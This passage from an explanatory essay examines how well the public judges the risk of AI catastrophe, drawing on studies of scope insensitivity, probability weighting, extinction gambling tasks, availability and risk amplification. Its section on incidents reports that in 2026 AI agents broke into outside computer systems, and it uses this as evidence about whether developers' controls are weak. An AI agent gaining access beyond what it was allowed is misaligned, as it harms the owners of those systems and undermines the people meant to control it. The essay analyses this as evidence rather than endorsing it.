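so $F$ must exceed 4.8 billion. Schubert and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the future could contain at least $10^{16}$ human lives. If he is right, each future life needs only about one two-millionth of the weight of a present life to make extinction uniquely bad.

But some people think that nobody loses anything by never being born. They give those lives a weight of zero, so even $10^{16}$ of them add up to zero. This can be a considered moral view, and it may be common. When the researchers asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

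The effect of the reminder is the best evidence that some people who gave the majority answer did not hold such a view. The reminder gave people little new information, yet in Britain it raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 50%. So about a quarter of the participants had probably not been thinking about the future when they answered. But the researchers put "the long-term consequences" in bold type, which may have hinted at the answer they wanted. Even with the reminder, half the participants still found the first difference greater. The utopian version is weaker evidence of neglect because it changes the facts. A person can consistently think that losing a perfect future would be uniquely bad and that losing an ordinary one would not.

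Schubert concludes in a blog post, also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, that lay views on this question may be "relatively unstable". People who work on the problem have firmer views. Among 28 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. The researchers recruited them partly through the effective altruism movement's newsletter, and the Centre for Effective Altruism helped fund Schubert and colleagues.

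The US and Oxford samples were the researchers' own replications. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) confirms the simpler finding that most people think extinction would be bad. Between 66% and 70% said so in two US samples and one Chinese sample. The two papers share an author, and the newer one focuses on how people rank extinction against other social problems, so it is not an independent test of the comparison with near-extinction.

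### Doubts about the surveys

If dollar answers express attitudes, as Kahneman and colleagues argue, then $80 is not what 2,000 birds are worth to anyone, and the flat offers are weak evidence of how people would spend real money. This argument does less to defend votes against the charge that they ignore the number of lives at stake, because a voter who supports a pause in AI development is also expressing approval, usually without an immediate bill to pay.

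In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) disputes the finding itself. He counts more than 30 tests that used separate groups, and blames poorly designed surveys for answers that don't rise with the number at stake. For example, suppose five endangered species share a habitat. People who are told that buying it will protect two of them may reasonably assume that the other three will also benefit, and so offer to pay as much as they would for all five.

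Carson also reexamined a famous claim by Kahneman that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. Reading the amounts from Kahneman's graph, he found that they would pay about 50% more. Carson points out that economic theory predicts people will pay more for more of what they want, but not how much more. Economists were still arguing over what counts as an adequate response when Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) wrote *On the adequacy of scope test results*. For extinction, the size of the increase is what matters, since a person whose concern barely grows with the number of lives at stake can still pass a test that looks for any increase.

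Another objection is that the shoppers had nothing to compare their number with. Boyle argues in his foreword to the 2010 edition of the bird study that buyers in a market see the alternatives, and that surveys showing several options can produce more sensitive answers. Comparison doesn't always help. In *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999), separate groups offered significantly more for a larger set of species, but people asked about both sets did not.

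Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be this century before reducing the risk should become society's top priority. The median answer was 20%. Among people who had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million, it was 9.5%. Considering the city first only roughly halved the required probability, even though extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people. It also had no significant effect when people chose between spending on extinction risks and on problems such as health care and homelessness.

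### Which way this pushes a vote

Scope insensitivity biases voters toward too little concern about AI catastrophe for the stakes. This holds even for voters who give future people no weight, because concern that levels off as the number of lives grows already discounts most of the 8 billion people alive now. Scope insensitivity would also help explain why Germans gave "destroys humanity" a lower risk score than criminal misuse of AI.

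However, the public's concern can be high even if it does not grow with the number of lives at stake. Someone who is equally alarmed by every AI accident, for example, will overreact to the small ones. In one of the US samples that Coleman and colleagues surveyed, the median respondent thought the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing extinction risks and guessed it spends 2%. When the question mentioned no other cause, 63% agreed that reducing these risks should be society's very highest priority. But when another US sample ranked eight problems, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

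Coleman and colleagues gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by losses. Although 85% of them solved at least two of three practice problems, the trained participants gave extinction no higher priority than untrained people did. The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, or that people care more about relieving present suffering.

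A referendum on AI alone could therefore pass easily among voters who would rank AI well below many other issues. The bias would do more damage in a general election, where AI competes with health care, or in a vote on a restriction with major downsides. If a pause meant giving up years of medical progress, voters would have to compare that loss with the possible deaths of billions, and they would give those deaths too little weight because their concern grows too slowly with the number of lives at stake.

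## Can people work with very small probabilities?

Someone who gives billions of deaths their full weight can still misjudge an extreme AI risk by mishandling its probability. Voters may have to decide how much a figure from a forecaster or newspaper matters, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe, or a pollster may ask them for a figure of their own. Experiments suggest that people handle stated probabilities tolerably well, with systematic distortions. But their own estimates can change by a factor of 600,000 when the question changes.

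### A curve for probabilities

Many people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. They usually pay more than the expected value each time, first for a tiny chance of a large gain and then to be rid of a tiny chance of a large loss. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman accounted for this in prospect theory, a model of how people choose between gambles. In the model, a probability $p$ affects a choice through a decision weight $w(p)$, which is larger than $p$ when $p$ is small. Their 1992 formula is

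$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated $\gamma$ at 0.69 for losses. For a probability of 0.001, the numerator is $0.001^{0.69}$, or about 0.0085, and the denominator is about 1.01. The weight is therefore about 0.008, so people react to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss as if it were about eight times as likely.

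| Stated probability of a loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.00007 | 72 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 8.4 |
| 1% | 0.040 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.9 |

The weights measure how much a probability affects people's choices, which can differ from how likely they believe the outcome is. A person can know that the chance of a loss is one in a thousand and still pay eight times the expected loss to avoid it. The top two rows are also guesses, because Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula only to probabilities between 1% and 99%, using 25 graduate students' choices about gambles for money. In their original 1979 paper, they thought that people might either exaggerate a very small probability or ignore it.

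Maier and colleagues point out that standard models of choice contain two opposing tendencies. People give small probabilities too much weight, which could make the public overreact to a small chance of extinction. But their concern also grows more slowly than the number of deaths, as $N^a$ for $N$ deaths, which reduces their reaction to very large tolls. The net effect depends on the exponent $a$. For small probabilities the weight is close to $p^{0.69}$, so a chance $p$ of $N$ deaths causes concern of about $p^{0.69} N^a$. The certain loss of $pN$ lives, which has the same expected toll, causes concern of $p^a N^a$. The gamble is therefore more worrying than the certain loss only if $a$ is above 0.69.

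With an exponent of 0.88, which Tversky and Kahneman estimated for money, a 1-in-1,000 chance of 8 billion deaths would cause 3.7 times as much concern as the certain death of 8 million people. With an exponent of 0.3, it would cause about a fifteenth as much. Nobody knows the right exponent for human lives, but if concern about deaths flattens as sharply as concern about birds did, overweighting small probabilities will not make up for it.

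### Learning the odds by living with them

Tversky and Kahneman told people the probabilities. Outside the laboratory, people often learn how common something is from experience, and they then tend to give rare events too little weight. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues showed this in 2004 by giving the same choices to two groups. One group read descriptions of the gambles. The other pressed buttons to draw as many sample outcomes from each gamble as they liked, then made one choice that counted.

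One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32 points. Among people who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who sampled outcomes instead. This is partly because people stopped sampling early, typically after about 15 draws in total. Someone who draws seven times from the risky gamble has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss.

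Olschewski (2023), in *The Future of Decisions From Experience*, notes that psychologists and economists have long studied decisions mainly by describing gambles to people. Much of the evidence for the claim that the public exaggerates small risks comes from people who had just read the odds. Maier and colleagues cite work in which experience influences choices more than a description does, even when people have both, although not every study finds this. They also cite a review of research on natural hazards which found that people barely consider a disaster's likelihood when judging its risk, but are strongly influenced by personal experience.

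Extinction is the extreme case because, as Maier and colleagues observe, anyone able to think about its probability has no experience of it. A voter who has used chatbots for years without disaster has seen only safe outcomes, and she probably would have seen the same if the yearly risk were 1%. She will give the danger too little weight if she judges by experience, but may give it too much if she relies on a forecaster's "1%".

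### Shocks and chemical plants

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong emotion can lead people to react to how bad an outcome would be with little regard to how likely it is. He calls this probability neglect. It is more extreme than the distortion described by the weighting curve, where a larger probability still counts for noticeably more.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested the idea in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. Some people faced a 1% chance of the bad outcome and others a 99% chance. The table shows the median answers.

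| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The answers about money almost match the weighting formula, which gives $0.79 and $18.90 when $20 is multiplied by the two weights. The answers about the shock varied far too little with probability to fit the formula. Making the shock 99 times as likely raised the price by less than half.

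Emotion may be only part of the explanation. A $20 loss is already in dollars, so anyone can take a fraction of it, but a shock has no obvious price. Each person also saw only one probability. Someone asked to price both a 1% and a 99% chance of a shock would surely have set the two prices further apart.

Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman studied much smaller probabilities in *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001). They described a chemical plant and told different groups that its yearly risk of causing a death was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. The groups' judgments of the plant hardly differed, although the first risk is 100 times the last. Probability weighting alone would still have left a 24-fold difference. People told the risks apart better when the researchers gave them detailed descriptions of other accident scenarios with a range of probabilities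 for comparison.

This result is closer to the AI case than the shocks are, and it may have a simpler cause than fear. Few people have any feeling for the difference between one in a million and one in 10 million, so without a comparison they learn only that the risk is small. Voters who hear that the risk from AI is 0.1% may therefore react the same way as voters who hear that it is 0.001%. The study also suggests that the problem can be partly fixed.

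### From 2% to one in 30 million

The best-known evidence on the probabilities people supply themselves comes from a survey that accompanied the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. It asked them to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

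These figures were unremarkable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median superforecaster in the tournament put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1% and the median expert put it at 6%. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger recalls first wondering whether the institute had learned anything by asking specialists instead of random people on the internet.

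The institute then asked the same respondents to complete the phrase "1 in X" for about ten events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
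| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction gives an expected loss of 160 million lives, while a chance of 1 in 30 million gives 267. Decision weights would shrink the gap between the two answers only to about 9,000-fold.

The second survey changed several things at once, including how the institute asked for the estimate, so the drop is hard to interpret. People mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election coverage, where figures below 1% are rare, so someone who means "very unlikely" may write 1% or 2% without intending anything so precise. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist, and then offered about 15%.

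The examples may also have worked as anchors, numbers that pull an estimate towards themselves whether or not they are relevant. A list that includes 1 in 10 million encourages answers in the millions. The institute found some evidence of this when it removed the lowest probabilities from the list and asked again. Several people chose the lowest number that remained. The "1 in X" format presumably had not changed, so the examples must have had an effect of their own, though this does not show how much of the original drop they caused.

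The respondents were also answering for a second time. People who are asked again right after reading a list of rare events can take it as a hint that their first answer was too high.

To separate these effects, a researcher could randomly assign new respondents to four groups, which would answer either in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without examples. The examples could take the same form as the answers, so the lightning example would read 0.0003% for people answering in percentages. If the examples lowered answers as much in percentages as in odds, the format would matter little. A fifth group could see only more likely events, such as rolling a five with a die, to test whether any list of examples lowers the answers or only a list of very rare events.

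The lower figures don't necessarily reflect the public's real opinion any better than the higher ones. Karger thinks that people who pick the lowest number on offer may be badly miscalibrated, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they are just trying to say that, most respondents had the same vague belief in both versions of the survey, and neither number measures it well. In both versions, the median estimate for extinction from AI was lower than the one for extinction from any cause. So it is possible that people can rank dangers sensibly even when they cannot put a number on them.

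Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet given the same test to superforecasters or AI experts. Their estimates would probably change less, because superforecasters practise with probabilities and many experts had settled views before the tournament. But even if changing the question lowered the experts' estimates by a factor only a thousandth as large as the public's, their median of 3% for extinction from AI would fall to 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. Until somebody runs the test, we can't assume that only the public's estimates depend on how the question is asked.

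### Can better questions help?

Researchers can test which way of asking produces the most accurate answers by using rare events whose frequency is known. In the same interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that lightning rarely kills people now while allergies to stings are fairly common, and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at about 1 in 50,000.

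Here, comparing two dangers raised the estimate and improved it because Rodriguez knew something about both. She could not have compared lightning with an AI catastrophe in the same way, and there is no table of past deaths to check an estimate of that risk against. Karger cautioned that one success did not show that examples help on average.

At the time of the interview, Pavel Atanasov, a forecasting researcher, was leading a large experiment on this problem. The first few hundred participants answered questions about rare events more accurately when asked in some ways than in others, but Karger did not yet know whether the difference would last. Goldstein and Rothschild, in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, offer some encouragement, though their paper is not about rare events. They controlled the information each person saw, so that there was a right answer, and found that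 lay intuitions about statistics could be highly accurate but depended strongly on how the researchers asked for them.

A method that works for bee stings could at least remove errors caused by the format, but it could not supply the missing knowledge about AI. Karger also suggests that people's views about what to do may vary much less than their probability estimates. If so, the instability of those estimates would matter less for a vote than for a forecast.

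### Playing with a known chance of extinction

People look considerably more capable when they don't have to estimate the probability themselves. In Maier and colleagues' Extinction Gambling Task, players choose 100 times between a safe and a risky lottery. The safe one pays a penny half the time and otherwise nothing. The risky one has a 47.5% chance of paying 10 pence, a 47.5% chance of paying nothing, and a 5% chance of "extinction", after which the player can earn nothing more. The researchers told players all these probabilities and gave them 20 practice rounds.

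The task has two versions. In the Keep version, players who go extinct keep what they have already won. In the Lose version, they forfeit that too. The researchers analysed data from 157 participants, of whom 90 played Keep and 67 played Lose.

In Keep, a risky choice pays 4.75 pence on average and a safe one 0.5 pence, so taking the risk gains 4.25 pence. It also carries a 5% chance of losing everything the player would have earned in later rounds. The gamble is worthwhile only if those later earnings are below 85 pence, since 5% of 85 is 4.25. They start above 85 pence and fall below it as fewer rounds remain, so the best strategy is to play safe for 56 rounds and then gamble in the remaining 44.

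In Lose, extinction also destroys past winnings, so a player who has been lucky has more to protect. In the last round, for example, gambling makes sense only for a player with less than 85 pence in the bank. The best strategy is to gamble more at first and play safer as winnings build up. Finding the exact strategy requires a computer to work backwards from the last round, and Maier and colleagues admit that they had not expected this pattern.

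| | Keep | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices at round 50 (estimated) | 47% | 10% |
| Trend over the game | More gambling | Less gambling |
| Players who survived all 100 rounds | 23% | 57% |
| Survival under the best strategy | 10% | 67% |

Players gambled far less when they had more to lose from extinction, and in both versions their behaviour changed in the right direction over the game. Their choices followed the best strategy very closely in Lose, but less closely in Keep. At round 50 of Keep, the best strategy was still to choose the safe lottery every time, but players gambled in nearly half of their choices. Yet more of them survived than would have under the best strategy, so they gambled too little overall as well as too early.

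Maier and colleagues conclude that people were too cautious in Keep and about right in Lose. The conclusion about Lose is less certain than it sounds. The difference between 57% and 67% was not statistically significant, but with only 67 players, the true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 69%. The stakes were also only pennies. And a 5% risk is large compared with many estimates for AI, so people who handle it well on a screen may still do poorly with a risk of one in 100,000.

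*Decision making under extinction risk*, the longer journal version of this research, gives a less favorable picture of people's decisions. It reports three experiments and adds a near-extinction event. Participants again chose strategies that were fairly good in broad terms, but they also chased losses, paid too little attention to how much was at stake, and neglected the future earnings they would lose to extinction. The last two errors resemble Schubert and colleagues' finding that people overlooked the future humanity would lose.

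In a related experiment, reported in *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, players faced extinction probabilities of 2.5%, 5% or 10% and could pay part of their earnings to halve the risk in that round. Halving a 10% risk removes 5 percentage points, four times as much as halving a 2.5% risk. Players spent too much against the small risks and too little against the larger ones, and went extinct more often than they would have under the best strategy. We would expect this pattern if the three risks feel more alike to people than they are, as the weighting curve implies.

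The same sluggishness appears when people divide money between several dangers. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, gave participants an imaginary $100 million to spend against three independent disasters, any of which would end humanity. Participants knew the probability of each disaster and how much the money would reduce it. Humanity has to survive all three, so the best allocation maximizes the product of the survival probabilities. A smaller improvement can therefore be better than a larger one. If the chances of surviving two disasters are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% rather than 3.2%.

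Participants spread the money too evenly. They put more where it would help more, but a simple model of their choices suggests that they responded to this at about 80% of the ideal strength, and to the starting chance of survival at only about 27%. As a result, they underfunded the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. Presenting the problem in terms of survival did not correct this. The error is serious if some risks are very high, but it hardly matters if all of them are small. When the chances of survival are 99% and 99.9%, for example, they are so close that putting money where it reduces risk the most is almost exactly right.

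People can use a stated probability to make a roughly sensible choice, though they respond too weakly to differences between probabilities. They cannot reliably estimate a small probability for an event like extinction, and the XPT survey gives no reason to trust even the order of magnitude of their estimates. In a vote on AI, nobody can tell voters the true probability, as the experimenters told their subjects. Voters instead hear conflicting estimates, such as the 0.1% and 25% from the two groups in Karger's project. The weighting formula implies that voters would treat this 250-fold difference as a 35-fold one, which is still large enough that a voter's reaction to the risk would depend heavily on which forecasters she believed.

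## Does public concern follow vivid events more than danger?

Most voters learn about AI accidents from the news, which reports failures but not the systems that worked. Critics of public votes therefore expect concern to follow news coverage rather than danger. The classic evidence for this comes from people's estimates of how often different causes of death occur, and it has held up poorly. Evidence on how people prepare for disasters is stronger, but it suggests that people neglect dangers they have never seen as readily as they overreact to ones they have just seen.

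### Forty-one ways to die

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman, who named it in 1973, thought it usually works, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable, as when a person who has just watched *Jaws* overestimates the risk of a shark attack.

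In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters pairs of causes of death and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. People could usually pick the deadlier cause if it killed at least twice as many as the other, but most were wrong about strokes and accidents even though the ratio was close to that.

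In another experiment, the researchers told students that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, then asked them to estimate the yearly deaths from 40 other causes. The table shows some of the average answers from 39 students.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Estimate divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 190 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 7.6 |
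| Floods | 205 | 863 | 4.2 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.41 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 0.45 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.05 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.05 |

The students overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They also seemed to give higher estimates for dramatic causes than for quiet ones. Homicide killed about half as many people as diabetes, but the students thought it killed four times as many.

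Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage was partly why people misjudge how common different causes of death are. Over 184 days, the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, reported 9.6 times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide, although suicide was more common, and it reported no deaths from diabetes. The researchers also told new students that publicity and memorability distort such estimates, and asked them to correct for it. These students did no better than students who got no warning.

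### The news or the neighbours?

This study became the standard example of news coverage distorting people's sense of danger. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, collected new answers in Germany to find out what people rely on. They compared several explanations. People might count the cases they remember among family, friends and acquaintances, or go by how familiar a disease's name is, measured partly by how often it appeared in print. Or they might have a roughly accurate sense of the frequencies, with their estimates pulled towards the average.

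Each explanation predicts what share of people will choose each answer when they compare two risks. Across 736 pairs, predictions based on remembered cases were typically off by 19.8 percentage points, compared with 20.5 for those based on blurred but accurate knowledge and 26.6 for those based on familiarity. These results are consistent with one form of the availability heuristic, but the examples people rely on seem to come more from their own lives than from newspapers.

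Hertwig and colleagues also doubt that overestimating rare causes of death is much of a bias. If we sort causes by actual deaths, people seem to overestimate the rare ones. But if we sort the same answers by estimated deaths, people seem to underestimate the causes they think are rare. This happens whenever two measures are imperfectly correlated. For example, very tall parents tend to have shorter children, and very tall children tend to have shorter parents, even if average height doesn't change between generations. Random error in people's estimates therefore explains much of the pattern, though Hertwig and colleagues don't claim that it explains all of it.

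The claim that people overestimate dramatic causes of death held up less well. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) tested it statistically on the 1978 American data, which the original paper had not done, and on the German data and a later Swiss study. The media over-reported dramatic causes in all three countries. The Americans had overestimated dramatic causes relative to quiet ones, but the Germans and the Swiss had not. Taken together, the data favoured no effect over an effect by about 7 to 1. Deaths in people's own social circles predicted their estimates far better than media coverage did.

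Pachur compared rankings, which can hide large errors in people's estimates. Someone who thinks tornadoes kill 688 people a year may still rank them correctly among causes of death. He cautions that his results concern estimates of frequency, and that the media may still affect how worried people are or which risks they want governments to address. The evidence on worry is mixed. One comparison of Americans and Hungarians found differences in perceived risk that matched differences in media coverage, but a study that followed people over time found no link between changes in coverage and changes in perceived risk.

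I doubt that this reassuring result carries over to AI catastrophe. The Germans and the Swiss could discount the news because they had a better sample, the deaths of people they knew. Nobody knows a victim of an AI catastrophe, so voters have little to judge by except news and fiction. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that vividness might distort judgment even more for hazards without good statistics, such as nuclear waste.

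### How worry spreads

A person's worry becomes a political force only when others share it. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) offers a framework for how this happens. Suppose an AI agent corrupts a hospital's records. An engineer writes a report, a regulator decides whether to issue a warning, a journalist picks out the most alarming detail, and a campaign group presents the accident as a step towards human extinction. Friends then discuss it and decide what it means. Kasperson and colleagues call each of these people or groups an amplification station, which can strengthen or weaken the message before passing it on.

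They expect heavy coverage to raise concern even if it is accurate. Open disagreement among experts may also raise concern, because it makes people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. This matters for AI, where forecasters disagree widely.

Public reactions can then cause harm of their own. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by over 25%, regardless of who made it. After the accident at Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted nuclear reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

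The process can also make people less concerned. Kasperson and colleagues mention indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious risks that attract little public interest. The framework is hard to test because it is compatible with both an outcry and indifference after an accident. Kasperson and colleagues present it as a starting point for a theory that might explain why only some risks cause an outcry.

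Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein proposed a more specific mechanism in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People who know little about a hazard treat other people's apparent worry as evidence. Some also voice the worry, or hide their doubts, to win approval. Each new statement makes the danger easier to call to mind, so more people speak up, and alarm can grow without any new evidence. Activists or companies that understand this may start a cascade on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein argue, for example, that public fear went well beyond the evidence of harm at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a buried chemical dump.

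Learning from other people is often sensible, but in a cascade people mistakenly count the same evidence more than once. If ten friends are worried about AI because they all watched the same video, their worry is one piece of evidence, not ten. The pressure to conform can also suppress concern. Someone who thinks that AI might kill everyone may keep quiet for fear of sounding ridiculous, and her friends will take her silence as a sign that there is nothing to discuss.

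### The disaster nobody remembers

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues that societies neglect extreme risks because they are rare, a problem he calls the "tragedy of the uncommons". People have no such disaster to recall, so they don't demand protection from one. They also become numb to enormous death tolls. The threat of punishment or lawsuits is also weak, because the disaster could destroy the courts and companies that the threat depends on.

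People's experience of floods affects whether they buy flood insurance. The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that insurance purchases in US communities rose by about 9% after a flood, then returned to their old level over roughly nine years. Purchases also rose among people in the same television market who had not been flooded, but by a third as much. In a place with decades of flood records, a single flood usually adds little information about the long-run risk. Gallagher's results fit a model in which people learn sensibly from the floods they know about but forget older floods, or never learned of them.

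People on a flood plain see a flood every few years, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. If people judge risks by the examples they remember (the availability heuristic), we would expect them to worry too little about the worst outcomes, then suddenly become concerned when something smaller goes wrong. So the heuristic does not support the charge that voters will panic about extinction.

Films complicate the question because Tversky and Kahneman's heuristic covers events that are easy to imagine as well as events that people remember. Decades of stories about murderous machines may have made an AI catastrophe easier to picture than most disasters that have never happened, but they may also have led people to think of it as fiction. Pachur's Swiss data offer a hint, since the measure of media exposure included films and novels and did not predict how often people thought each cause of death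 occurred.

CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on how to mobilize the public, reports that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting engagement. It attributes this to barriers such as people's wish to avoid thinking about death and the lack of any connection to their own lives, and says that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms such as lost jobs. This fits Wiener's argument, but people may also lose interest because they have considered these messages and don't believe them.

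### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics fear that the most dramatic story about AI will draw public attention away from harms that are already happening. *Big bang, low bar*, which defends taking existential risk seriously, describes a *Nature* editorial that made this argument and urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, even an accurate warning about extinction could make public judgment worse overall.

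*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's potential benefits. The researchers then compared how concerned the groups were about catastrophe and about present harms.

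The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, participants were much more worried about present harms throughout. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, disputes this comparison. Its interpretation of the data is that people thought catastrophe less likely than present harms but expected it to have a greater impact. If so, they were judging probability and severity separately, as competent judges should.

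These experiments are good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed supply of worry. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, praised the paper and said he had been wrong. He distinguishes what individuals think from how advocacy groups compete to influence policy, but he doesn't believe distraction has occurred there either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes the question as still open for institutions, which have to divide funding, expertise and regulators' time.

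The experiments are less informative about availability. Headlines raised concern about catastrophe, but a headline both makes a danger easier to imagine and suggests that someone credible believes in it. Greater concern about present harms also has two explanations. People can recall examples of these harms, and the harms are more likely, since some have already happened.

### When should an incident raise concern?

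Between July and September 2026, AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into outside computer systems. If the public became more worried about AI catastrophe afterwards, that could be a sensible response, because a break-in can be evidence about whether developers control their systems. Critics could still call it a clear case of availability, because nothing close to a catastrophe had occurred.

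Bayes' rule gives the amount by which she should change it. Imagine a voter who thinks there is a 20% chance that developers' controls are weak ($W$) and an 80% chance that they are sound ($S$). She expects a break-in ($B$) in any given year with a probability of 50% if controls are weak and 5% if they are sound. Her odds after learning of a break-in are her earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of those two probabilities:

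$$\frac{P(W \mid B)}{P(S \mid B)} = \frac{0.20}{0.80} \times \frac{0.50}{0.05} = 2.5.$$

Odds of 2.5 to 1 mean a 71% chance that controls are weak. If she puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 5% with weak controls and 0.1% with sound ones, her overall estimate rises from 1.1% to 3.6%. She is right to more than triple her estimate, even if the incident hurt nobody.

The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the ratio of 10 between the two probabilities. That ratio measures the break-in's signal potential, which even a deadly accident can lack. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of a train crash, which may cause little alarm because everyone understands trains. The result also depends on what the voter believed beforehand. If she was already 90% sure that controls were weak, she should become only slightly more worried, because she learns little from the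 break-in.

Several patterns would point to availability instead. One is that people become more concerned when they hear about the same event again. A second news report about the same break-in adds no evidence, so the voter should stay at 71%. If she treats it as a second, independent break-in, she multiplies her odds by 10 again and reaches 96%.

Concern can also fade faster than the evidence justifies. Each quiet year is some evidence that controls are sound, because the chance of a year without a break-in is 95% if they are sound and 50% if they are weak. One such year should lower the voter's probability that controls are weak from 71% to 57%, and she would need about three and a half to return to 20%. If her concern is back where it started after three quiet months, she has probably forgotten the incident, much as people on flood plains forget floods.

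If investigators then find that the agents were in a badly designed test, where a break-in was equally likely with weak or sound controls, the ratio is 1 instead of 10, and she should go back to 20%. Someone who accepts that finding but stays at 71% is reacting to the memory of the event rather than to what it showed about the controls.

A single poll can't show any of these patterns. Data for Progress ran its survey on halting advanced AI development after the first disclosures, so the survey doesn't show how many of the same voters would have supported a halt in June. Pollsters would have to ask similar samples the same question before the break-ins, soon after them and months later, then compare the changes with news coverage and investigators' findings. Even then, the cause would be uncertain, because other AI news would have come out in the meantime. An experiment could test the cause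 better by giving all participants the same facts about a break-in and also showing dramatic footage to a randomly chosen half. If the footage added no information, any extra rise in that group's risk estimates would be due to vividness.

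## What do people say about AI catastrophe, and how stable are their answers?

In polls from 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who appear to take extinction from AI seriously ranges from 16% to 73%. Much of this range comes from differences in what the polls ask, since people can be concerned about a danger without thinking it likely. Their probability estimates vary even more. The public's ranking of AI among other threats and its wish for more restraint on AI are steadier, but an average can stay steady even when individuals change their answers every time they are asked.

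### From 16% to 73%

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, which found that 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The university's interviewers call randomly generated phone numbers, as Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) explains for a June survey. This produces a probability sample, meaning that chance determines who gets the call. Many online polls instead survey volunteers and weight their answers to match the population.

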